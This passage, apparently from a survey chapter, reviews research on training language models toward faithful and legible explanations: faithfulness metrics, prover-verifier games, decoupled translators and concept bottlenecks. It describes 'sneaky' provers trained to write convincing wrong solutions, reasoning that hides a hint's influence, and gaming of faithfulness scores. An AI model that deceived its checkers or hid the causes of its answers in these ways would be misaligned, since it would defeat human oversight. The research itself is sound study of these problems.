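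FRODO's preference pairs reflect whether the reasoning is correct, not whether the model uses it. *FRIT* (Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues, 2025) builds pairs by testing whether each step of the model's own reasoning affects its answer. It replaces a step with an unrelated fact, lets the model continue from there, and checks whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, FRIT deletes the step and has the model rewrite the reasoning from that point. It repeats this until every step affects the answer, and uses the result as the preferred output. The rejected output is the original reasoning with a random step replaced by an irrelevant fact.

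The gains in faithfulness were small. On school mathematics problems, the share of steps that mattered rose from 63.2% to 66.6% for Mistral 7B. In the other five comparisons it rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points, and for Qwen3 8B the gains were smaller than the standard errors. Accuracy often rose more, for example from 35.0% to 42.6% for Mistral on the same problems. Swaroop and colleagues attribute this to greater faithfulness. But every rejected output contains an irrelevant fact, so DPO may instead have taught the models to stay on topic.

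They built new pairs at the start of each of three training rounds so that the pairs would not become outdated as the model changed, a problem they call faithfulness drift.

### Matching attributions

Admoni and colleagues applied the recipe to explanations that a model writes after its answer. Their metric compares the input words that drove the answer with those that drove the explanation. An attribution method ranks the $m$ input words by importance for each of the two, and the score is the rank correlation

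$$1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between word $i$'s two ranks. In a question about sailing, Llama 3.2 3B chose the answer "windy", mainly because of the words "sails" and "windy". An explanation that the wind fills the sails scored 0.25, and one that dwelt on calm seas scored 0.08.

The table shows the average score before and after DPO. Admoni and colleagues used two attribution methods, LIME and layer integrated gradients (LIG), and trained and tested separate models with each. LIG adds up the model's sensitivity to each word as the input changes from a blank baseline to the actual text.

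| Model and dataset | LIME | LIG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, common sense | 0.182 → 0.206 | 0.425 → 0.437 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, easy science | 0.120 → 0.149 | 0.456 → 0.471 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, common sense | 0.225 → 0.247 | 0.367 → 0.419 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, easy science | 0.207 → 0.232 | 0.432 → 0.462 |

The improvements are consistent but modest. Some seem larger as percentages. The paper reports that the average score of the worst explanations nearly doubled on the science questions, but it rose only from −0.019 to 0.018. Qwen2.5 7B barely improved, with its worst explanations going from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

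Accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point on the datasets used for training. On two other datasets, the LIME-trained models' scores also improved, but the larger model's accuracy fell by up to 3.6 points. That drop amounts to about ten questions in a small test set, so it may be due to chance.

SFT on the same preferred explanations made the score worse. For Llama 3.1 8B on the common-sense questions, it fell from 0.182 to 0.107. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the model needs to see rejected explanations too. Another likely reason is that the score depends on both the text and the model. SFT can teach a model to write the same words, but it also changes the model, which may then produce those words in response to different parts of the input.

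The gains also depended on the attribution method. Models that improved according to one method, LIME or LIG, mostly did not improve according to the other. The two methods ranked the same explanation first out of five about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings would agree as often, though Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. A second similarity measure also improved, and they argue from this that the training did not exploit quirks of either method. However, that measure uses the same attributions, so it would share their quirks.

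### Constructing faithful explanations

Choosing the best of a model's own explanations has limited value when none of them is very faithful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* reports experiments in constructing better ones. The researchers find the word whose removal most lowers the probability of the model's prediction, and use it to write an explanation in one of three styles. In "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, the attribution style names the word "hate", the redaction style blanks it out, and the counterfactual style replaces it with a word such as "love". An explanation passes the faithfulness test if making the corresponding edit changes the prediction.

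They used SFT to train two sizes of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, on the sentiment of tweets, the topics of news stories and whether one sentence follows from another. The pass rate rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, style and task. For the larger model on sentiment, it rose from 14% to 26% for attribution, from 11% to 20% for redaction and from 30% to 60% for counterfactuals. SFT may have succeeded here because the target explanations were much better than the model's own. *FoCus* also obtained large gains from SFT on constructed data, using reasoning that lists a problem's conditions and refers back to them. The largest gain in measured faithfulness was between 23% and 31%, depending on the model.

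Training in one style also improved the others. For example, a model trained only to name the important word became better at blanking it out or replacing it. This is encouraging, although all three styles depend on identifying the word that matters most. Transfer to new tasks was weaker. After training on sentiment in the attribution style, the larger model's pass rate rose by 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4 on news topics, while the other two styles did not transfer reliably. When the models could use any number of words, only the attribution style improved consistently at each explanation length.

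Accuracy fell sharply in some cases, although the paper reports no significant loss. In the worst of the three styles, accuracy on news topics fell from 75.0% to 53.2% for the smaller model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the larger. These losses also make the pass rates harder to interpret, because a model whose predictions are less certain may change them more easily. A control experiment suggests that this affects the pass rates. When the researchers trained the larger model on correct labels instead, its accuracy on news topics rose to 90.5%, but its pass rate in the attribution style fell from 19% to 10%.

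### Six metrics under optimisation

Each of these projects mainly used its own definition of faithfulness, so their results don't show whether training on one metric improves another. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the FaithMATE framework to test this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. It applies the same training recipe to chains of thought, changing only the metric, and then scores every trained model on all six metrics below. The times are averages per example on one A100 graphics processor.

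| Metric | Test | Sign of faithfulness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut off a third of the reasoning | Answer becomes less likely | 0.04 s |
| Inserted mistake | Replace a word with its opposite and let the model write the rest | Answer becomes less likely | 3.9 s |
| Paraphrase | Reword the first part and let the model write the rest | Answer stays equally likely | 5.4 s |
| Blanking | Replace the reasoning with dots | Answer becomes less likely | 0.04 s |
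| Attribution agreement | Compare the input words behind the answer with those behind the reasoning | The two match | 5 min |
| Unlearning | Remove the knowledge in each step from the model | Answer changes | 20 min |

For truncation, inserted mistakes and blanking, the score is $\hat{z} - \hat{z}'$, where $\hat{z}$ and $\hat{z}'$ are the probabilities of the original answer before and after the change. For paraphrases, the ideal score is zero. Attribution agreement resembles Admoni and colleagues' metric but uses Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words.

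The unlearning metric comes from Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They point out that deleting a step from the text leaves its content in the model's parameters, so the model may be able to reconstruct it. They therefore train the model to make a step $s$ less likely, with the loss

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(s \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

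Apart from the factor in front, this is the DPO loss with only a rejected output. A KL penalty protects the model's other knowledge. After a step is unlearned, the model answers the question again without reasoning, to test whether its answer has changed. For Llama 3 8B, unlearning a step left at least 95.7% of answers to other questions from the same dataset unchanged, so the intervention is fairly precise.

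If unlearning a step changes the model's answer, that is evidence that the model relied on what the step describes. An unchanged answer is only weak evidence that it didn't, because the unlearning may have failed or the model may know another way to reach the answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the score as a lower bound on faithfulness. They also found that people did not find the most influential steps, as measured by this test, especially plausible. FaithMATE uses the share of steps whose removal changes the answer.

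Sun and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA, which has science questions with a relevant fact supplied, and LogiQA, which has logic puzzles. They sampled 40 chains of thought for each question and used both SFT and DPO. Attribution agreement was too slow for training, so it served only as a test. If $c$ is the original model's reasoning and $c'$ is its reasoning after training on metric $f_i$, the transfer to metric $f_j$ is

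$$\delta(f_i, f_j) = f_j(c') - f_j(c).$$

A positive value means that training on one metric improved the other. The table shows the average over six runs on OpenBookQA (three models, each with SFT and DPO).

| Trained on | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Blanking | Paraphrase | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | +0.029 | −0.004 | +0.020 | −0.002 | +0.033 |
| Inserted mistake | +0.023 | +0.036 | +0.013 | −0.019 | +0.010 |
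| Blanking | +0.030 | +0.011 | +0.018 | −0.003 | +0.040 |
| Paraphrase | +0.023 | −0.005 | +0.020 | +0.009 | +0.021 |
| Unlearning | +0.022 | +0.003 | +0.020 | −0.019 | +0.048 |

Training on the unlearning metric improved scores on the other five metrics in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Sun and colleagues conclude that this metric is the most reliable target for general improvement. However, the LogiQA count leaves out Llama after SFT, where four of the five metrics got worse, and including it gives 24 of 30. Training on the four metrics that alter the text improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, which is at least as consistent as the improvement from training on the unlearning metric.

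Training on unlearning improved those four metrics in 36 of 48 cases (75%), again including Llama after SFT. Training on one of the four improved the other three in 96 of 144 cases (67%). Unlearning's advantage is small for a metric that takes 20 minutes per example. Blanking takes a fraction of a second, and training on it raised the unlearning score by about 80% as much as training on unlearning directly.

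The metrics also conflict. Training on inserted mistakes worsened the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases, including all six on OpenBookQA. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model became more sensitive to any change in its reasoning, even changes that preserve the meaning. Most of the ten paraphrases they checked did preserve the meaning, so bad paraphrasing is probably not the cause. Training on unlearning lowered the paraphrase score by about the same amount on OpenBookQA.

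DPO produced an average improvement of 0.020 across all metrics, compared with 0.013 for SFT. It improved the metric it was training on in 29 of 30 cases, compared with 26 for SFT. SFT had failed with attribution matching, but it did not fail here.

Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every run, by an average of 7.8 percentage points with SFT and 6.3 with DPO. On LogiQA it rose in 17 of 30 runs, and the average change was less than 0.1 points. Greater faithfulness and practice on similar questions may both have helped on OpenBookQA's science questions. Comparing these models with ones trained on randomly chosen reasoning would help separate the two effects.

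### Optimising a proxy

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that no true measure of faithfulness exists and that all six metrics are proxies. Any proxy can reward something other than faithfulness, and training makes this more likely because it reinforces whatever raises the score.

In one reported example, Qwen2.5 7B had to say which wheel would stop a car fastest. Before training, it reasoned that dry brake pads work best but chose the wheel with wet ones. After training, it chose the wet pads again, reasoning that water increases friction by acting as a bonding agent. Its truncation score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The reasoning now supports the answer, but it is false, and we can't tell from the score whether the model chose the wet pads because of this argument or invented the argument to fit its choice.

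In another example, Qwen was asked how we can see that fur colour is inherited. It gave the decisive reason before going through the options, so cutting off the end made no difference and the truncation score was zero. After training, it went through the options first and scored 0.96. Sun and colleagues describe the original response as post-hoc rationalisation, in which a model settles on an answer and then justifies it. That may be right, but someone who states their main reason first can be sincere, and a model can raise this score just by delaying the reason.

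A model can also raise several scores by becoming less robust. Sun and colleagues combined the parameter changes from two Llama models, one trained on truncation and the other on blanking. The combined model's truncation score was 0.376, compared with 0.121 before training and no more than 0.167 for either model alone. But its paraphrase score moved further from zero, from −0.022 to −0.040. Sensitivity to the reasoning is useful when the reasoning itself changes, but it is a weakness when only the wording changes or when the model should notice and correct a mistake.

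People can't easily judge faithfulness either, because they can't observe the process that an explanation is supposed to describe. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares human labels with a metric that removes reasoning steps, and concludes that such metrics fail to detect unfaithful reasoning when the model's answer is wrong. The labels also needed checking, because the benchmark's documentation had swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. Anyone who relied on the documentation would have drawn conclusions about the wrong group.

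Metrics can also disagree because they measure different things. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gave three small models hints such as a professor's opinion. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning did not mention it in at least 80% of cases. Yet up to 60% of these chains of thought passed the blanking test, and for Llama 3.2 3B at least half of the testable ones passed the unlearning test. The hint had apparently influenced the reasoning, which then influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava regard many such explanations as incomplete rather than unfaithful, and warn against training models merely to mention hints.

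They support this by sampling repeatedly. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once for nearly 90% of questions. For hints hidden in metadata or in visual markers, however, extra attempts hardly helped. Someone who reads a single explanation also gains nothing from a better one the model might have written. In the Rome example, the user's remark may lead the model to write about New York's winters, and the model may then base its answer on what it wrote. The reasoning would pass the blanking test but still leave out the remark's influence, which the user most needs to know about.

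Sun concludes that no single metric is sufficient across all tasks. One sensible precaution is to judge a trained model by metrics of a different kind from those used in training. An improvement on both truncation and blanking could come entirely from greater sensitivity to the text. The improvement would be more convincing if the paraphrase score also held up and the model disclosed cues like those Hase and Potts use in Counterfactual Simulation Training. FaithMATE leaves out tests with planted cues because their results depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. It is still unknown, then, whether training on any of its metrics would make a model more likely to mention the user's remark.

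## Training solutions that a weaker checker can follow

People often care more about whether a model's answer is right than about how the model reached it. A solution is legible if a less capable reader can tell whether it is correct. In the Rome example, a model could answer "Rome" and add that Rome lies at about 41.9° north and New York at about 40.7°. Anyone with an atlas can check this, whether the model compared the latitudes or remembered the answer. An explanation can therefore be legible without being faithful, and a faithful account of the model's reasoning may be too complicated to check.

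Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call this "verifiability without transparency". In their example, a conference organiser wants to know whether a model's schedule contains conflicts. If the schedule has to meet $J$ requirements and the organiser checks one at random, the check catches a faulty schedule with a probability of at least $1/J$, however well the model defends it. Most solutions don't have such a convenient test, so some researchers train a second model to check them.

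### The prover-verifier game

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses two models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The prover writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and the verifier, a much smaller model that stands in for a human reader, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prompt tells the prover whether to write a correct solution (the "helpful" role) or an incorrect one (the "sneaky" role), and in both roles the prover has to get the verifier to accept the solution.

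The training is meant to achieve two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover trying to fool it. The sneaky prover supplies the difficult examples that the verifier needs to become sound.

Training alternates between the two models, and both start each round from their original parameters:

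1. The verifier learns from solutions by the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct. Its loss is essentially the reward model's loss from RLHF, with a correct solution as the preferred output and an incorrect one as the rejected output.
2. The prover then trains against the new verifier by reinforcement learning.

Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's solutions to the same problem. The helpful prover earns

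$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution is correct} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution is incorrect} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

For the sneaky prover, the first two cases are swapped. This reward gives more weight to being convincing than to being correct. The helpful prover loses very little for an incorrect solution that scores slightly above average, but loses a full point for a correct one that scores slightly below average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that always ranked correct solutions higher, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the mistakes.

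The sneaky solutions became much subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Alex sells 60% of 120 glasses of lemonade, and the task is to find how many are left. An early sneaky solution contained remarks about lemonade being a sweet drink and speculation about pressure from Alex's relatives, yet the verifier gave it a high score. A later one was for a problem about how many gallons of paint to buy to cover 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet per gallon. It was clear and orderly, but it gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer was four gallons instead of three.

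The verifier also became harder to fool. When Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack it, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute withstood every attack after the first round, while one with a thousandth was still vulnerable several rounds later. A verifier with a ten-thousandth was probably too weak to check anything, and training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes.

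### Tests with people

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They gave 75 paid raters up to 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected almost 16,000 judgements.

For comparison, they trained a prover on correctness alone. It began to solve each problem in several ways within one solution, and its text later became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Raters judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than those of the original model. Raters became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end they judged them about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

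The incorrect solutions in this test were mistakes that the prover had made in its helpful role. Only the ten raters in an earlier pilot saw deliberately misleading solutions, and their accuracy on these fell from round to round. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. The game probably makes ordinary mistakes easier for people to spot, but there is no good evidence that it protects them from deception, and it also trains a model to deceive.

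Training for legibility lowered the prover's accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60%, compared with about 80% for the prover trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They warn that their experiment may overstate it, because the prover had to use the same text to find the answer and to convince the verifier. The two roles also shared one set of parameters, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. The reward may also have contributed, because it can favour a convincing mistake over an unconvincing correct solution.

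### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite its reasoning for the reader. Kim and Lee built this and call it a decoupled game. They first trained a solver, Llama 2 7B, on correctness alone and then froze it. A translator, based on the same model, receives the problem and the solver's text and writes a new solution. In its faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer and convince a small verifier. In its sneaky role, it also receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

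Kim and Lee prove a theorem about an idealised game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the translators respond as well as they can. The game is in equilibrium, so that no player can gain by changing strategy, exactly when three conditions hold:

- The faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier accepts the faithful translation whenever that answer is correct.
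- The verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach such an equilibrium. It also doesn't require the translation to contain any reasoning, because "correct" refers only to the final answer. A verifier that could solve every problem alone would satisfy the conditions even if each translation were just a number. A translation needs an argument only because the verifier is weak, and the theorem does not model this weakness.

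The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy has almost disappeared, but the design makes this nearly inevitable because the translator is given the solver's answer and told to end with it, which it did 99.8% of the time. The comparison with the ordinary game also favours the new method, because the prover in that game had no room to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of the prover's low accuracy.

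The sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translations became shorter and more structured. However, Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, so it remains unclear whether they are more legible.

The solver gets 43% of the problems wrong, so the treatment of wrong answers matters. In the idealised game, the faithful translator gets a higher reward for a convincing translation even when the solver's answer is wrong, so it has the same incentive as the sneaky one. In training, Kim and Lee turn that reward into a penalty when the answer is wrong. However, they also deduct 2 points from any translation that scores below the average of its group. With four translations in a group, the penalty for a convincing one can't exceed about 1.7, so the least convincing translations of a wrong answer still receive the lowest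 rewards, even though readers would want translations of wrong answers to look as doubtful as possible.

### The translation and the solver's reasoning

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver's text. This is much weaker than faithfulness to what produced the answer. They instruct the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does.

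In one of their examples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver calculates $3 \times 42 = 126$, adds $42 + 126$ and answers 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translation gives 42 and 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation gives the same two numbers but answers 126. A reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right.

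Kim and Lee present the shorter translation as an improvement. The addition is easy here, but a similar gap in a harder problem could make the solution impossible to check. One way to look for such gaps is to measure coverage, a term from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). Coverage is whether a text contains all the reasoning a reader needs to reach the answer. If the translation had lower coverage than the solver's text, the translator would be dropping steps.

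Researchers could go further by replacing the solver's method with a different one that leads to the same answer, then checking whether the translation changes to match. If the translation stayed the same, the translator would be writing its own proof rather than translating the solver's. Kim and Lee did not run this counterfactual test.

Even a translator that passed it would be faithful only to the solver's text, and if that text is misleading, the translation would be too. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares when nine open models settled on an answer internally with when the answer appeared in their reasoning. The two often differed, most commonly because the model kept reasoning after it had settled.

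The translator could also hide something the solver disclosed. Suppose the solver writes that it will go with New York because the user seems sure. That would probably lower the verifier's score, so training would reward the translator for replacing it with an argument about winters. The solver's text is therefore the better source for what caused the answer. The decoupled game at least doesn't train that text to be legible, which matters because Kirchner and colleagues worry that such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

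### Reasoning that another model can continue

A legibility reward doesn't always lower accuracy, even when one model does all the work. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, cut off a model's solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and have a smaller model finish it. The reward is

$$R = 0.1\,\mathbf{1}[\text{own answer correct}] + \mathbf{1}[\text{smaller model's answer correct}] + R_{\text{format}},$$

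where $R_{\text{format}}$ encourages a well-formed response. The table compares this with training on correctness and format alone.

| Model and test | Correctness | With continuation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, grade-school mathematics | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME 2024 competition | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, graduate-level science | 33.0% | 34.8% |
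| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 50.0% | 45.0% |

Qwen improved on every test, while Llama lost five points but became more consistent. When Lee and colleagues took the most common of 64 answers from Llama, accuracy was 63.4% with the continuation reward and 59.8% without it.

This reward captures only part of legibility, because it measures whether a weaker reader can get from the text to the right answer but not whether they would notice a wrong one. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) examined how the two are connected, using a similar measure on reasoning from 12 open models. In mathematics, small models judged the correctness of reasoning more accurately when it came from models that scored well on the measure. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once they controlled for length, probably because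 the small models lacked the necessary facts.

Roytburg and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weaker models, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so a model can do well at both. Among correct solutions, the scores of three reward models were almost unrelated to usefulness, so training on such scores alone is unlikely to make reasoning more legible.

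### The language reward in DeepSeek-R1

Large-scale training has used a much simpler criterion. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it first trained a model called R1-Zero with GRPO, using rewards only for correct answers and the required format. The model reasoned well, but its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek began with SFT on several thousand more readable examples and then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

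$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the chain of thought in the target language}}{\text{all words of the chain of thought}}.$$

DeepSeek added this reward to the others. It reports that the reward slightly lowered performance, but kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. The evidence for this drop comes from a separate experiment on a 7B model, where mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

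The large model's scores don't isolate the effect of the language reward. R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the problems in the AIME 2024 competition. The new model solved 59.0% after the initial SFT, 74.0% after reinforcement learning with the language reward and 79.8% at the end of training. DeepSeek attributes the low initial score to the small number of SFT examples.

The loss of accuracy may be greater in languages that a model knows less well. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that removing a similar reward raised a small multilingual model's accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English, which is of little use to people who can't read English.

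A chain of thought in the right language can still be confused or incomplete. Emmons and colleagues had a language model grade DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which scored 99.2% for readability and 98.1% for coverage, although it occasionally switched to Chinese and sometimes left out most of the calculations. They graded only reasoning that had led to a correct answer, so the scores don't measure whether a reader would have caught a mistake.

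## Building named concepts into the model or its reward model

A model with a concept bottleneck estimates how strongly each named concept applies to the input, then has to predict the answer from those estimates. This ensures that the estimates influence the answer in the second step, whereas a written explanation may have no influence on it. Changing an estimate and rerunning that step shows what the estimate contributed to the answer. It remains uncertain whether the estimates measure the concepts they are named after.

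### The original design

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained image models, including one that grades the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays. One network $g$ converts an X-ray $x$ into ten numbers for concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and another network $f$ predicts the grade $y$ from those numbers. The training data include both the grade and radiologists' values $c$ for the concepts.

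The two networks can train separately, with $f$ learning either from the radiologists' values (independent training) or from the estimates of a finished $g$ (sequential training). Joint training adjusts both networks at once to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big],$$

where $L_Y$ measures the error in the answer and $L_{C_j}$ the error in concept $j$. A large $\lambda$ keeps the estimates close to the radiologists' values. With a small $\lambda$, $g$ can bend the concepts to suit the task, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. The second task was to identify 200 species of bird using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

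| Training | X-ray grade (root mean square error) | Bird species (error rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same concepts when they assign the grade. On birds, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than six with the other two methods.

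A bottleneck also lets people correct the model. When Koh and colleagues replaced the estimates of just two concepts with the radiologists' values, the error on X-rays fell from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$, inserting the true values made the predictions slightly worse, because $f$ had learned to use the units as signals for something other than the concepts they were named after.

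### Concept layers for text

Few text datasets come with concept labels. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, produced the labels automatically and built text classifiers called CB-LLMs. For a classifier that decides whether a Yelp review is positive or negative, the method works as follows:

1. **Generating concepts.** ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews and "amazing flavors" for positive ones. Yelp has 248 concepts in total.
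2. **Scoring.** An embedding model $\mathcal{E}$ turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score of concept $c_i$ for review $x$ is $S_i(x) = \mathcal{E}(c_i) \cdot \mathcal{E}(x)$.
3. **Correction.** Let $\mathcal{M}(c_i)$ be the class for which ChatGPT proposed the concept, and $y$ the true class of the review. The corrected score is
$$S_i^{\text{ACC}}(x) = \begin{cases} S_i(x) & \text{if } S_i(x) > 0 \text{ and } \mathcal{M}(c_i) = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$
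4. **Training the concept layer.** A pretrained language model $f_{\text{LM}}$ and a new layer $f_{\text{CBL}}$, with one unit per concept, learn to reproduce the corrected scores:
$$\max_{\theta_1, \theta_2} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \text{Sim}\big(f_{\text{CBL}}(f_{\text{LM}}(x; \theta_1); \theta_2),\, S^{\text{ACC}}(x)\big),$$
where Sim is a variant of cosine similarity.
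5. **Training the linear layer.** After setting negative activations to zero, which gives $A^+(x)$, a final layer learns to predict the class:
$$\min_{W, b}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\text{CE}\big(W A^+(x) + b,\, y\big)\Big] + \lambda R(W).$$
CE is the usual classification loss, averaged over the training texts. The penalty $R$ pushes most weights to zero, so only a few concepts count towards each class.

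The contribution of concept $j$ to class $i$ is $W_{ij} A_j^+(x)$. Scoring took about 1.6 hours for the largest datasets, which have 560,000 texts, whereas labelling 1,000 texts with a language model took 8.8 hours.

The table gives accuracy on film reviews (SST2), Yelp reviews, news stories (AG News) and encyclopedia entries (DBpedia). The black-box model is RoBERTa, an older language model, fine-tuned without a concept layer. The method in the third row combines two earlier bottleneck methods and uses Llama 3 to label the concepts in 1,000 texts per dataset.

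| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 0.9012 | 0.9312 | 0.9009 | 0.9831 |
| CB-LLM with correction | 0.9407 | 0.9806 | 0.9453 | 0.9928 |
| Concepts labelled by Llama 3 | 0.9270 | 0.9534 | 0.8972 | 0.9843 |
| Black-box model | 0.9462 | 0.9778 | 0.9508 | 0.9917 |

With the correction, the CB-LLM comes within 0.6 percentage points of the black-box model on two datasets and slightly exceeds it on the other two. Without the correction, it is up to five points behind. The uncorrected version also did worse than the earlier methods on three of the four datasets, although Sun and colleagues say it significantly outperforms them.

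### Leakage

The correction raises accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, and the only information it adds is the class label. Suppose a customer loves a restaurant but complains about the prices. The embedding model gives "overpriced" a positive score, and the correction sets it to zero because the review is positive. The unit therefore learns to detect complaints about price only in negative reviews. In the training targets, any non-zero score for a negative concept means the review is negative. The final layer could do well by checking which group of units is active, regardless of which concepts the individual units are named after.

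This is a form of concept leakage, in which a unit carries information that helps predict the answer but doesn't belong to the concept. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, illustrate it with a model that classifies photos of celebrities as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its unit for "young". Leakage often improves accuracy, so measuring accuracy doesn't expose the problem.

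CB-LLMs can reasonably be defended against this criticism. The model doesn't receive the label at test time, so its accuracy is genuine and only the names of the units are in doubt. The correction also removes some scores that are real mistakes. For example, an embedding model may give "amazing flavors" a high score for a review that says the flavours were far from amazing. Within a class, the targets still differ between concepts.

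Sun and colleagues' case study gives some support to these replies. One review praised the lobster tails but complained about the price, and the model classified it as negative. When they switched off the "overpriced" unit, the "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" units dominated and the prediction became positive. If the units merely copied the predicted class, units for both classes would not have been active at once. Switching off "overpriced" changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. According to a separate language model, 79% of those reviews strongly implied that something was overpriced, which leaves 564 without a clear complaint about price. The 79% would also be more informative alongside the same figure for negative reviews whose predictions didn't change.

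Human raters judged how well each unit's name fitted the texts that activated it most. On a five-point scale, the CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and the earlier methods 2.75, although both scored 3.47 on film reviews. The texts that activate a unit most are the easiest cases. Positive reviews that complain about the price would be more informative, because the concept is negative but the class is positive.

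The bird models show that concept labels derived from the class don't always cause this problem. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes, so their concept labels also depended only on the species. But many species have black wings, so a unit for black wings can't identify a species by itself. In a CB-LLM, by contrast, each concept belongs to a single class, and sentiment classification has only two classes.

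Debole and colleagues measure leakage by comparing a model's estimates with true concept labels. They sort the $k$ concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, weakest first. For each $\ell$, they train one simple classifier on the true labels of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the model's estimates of them. If the estimates predict the answer better than the true labels do, they must contain something extra. With $\text{gap}_\ell$ as the difference in F1 score, the measure is

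$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max(\text{gap}_\ell, 0),$$

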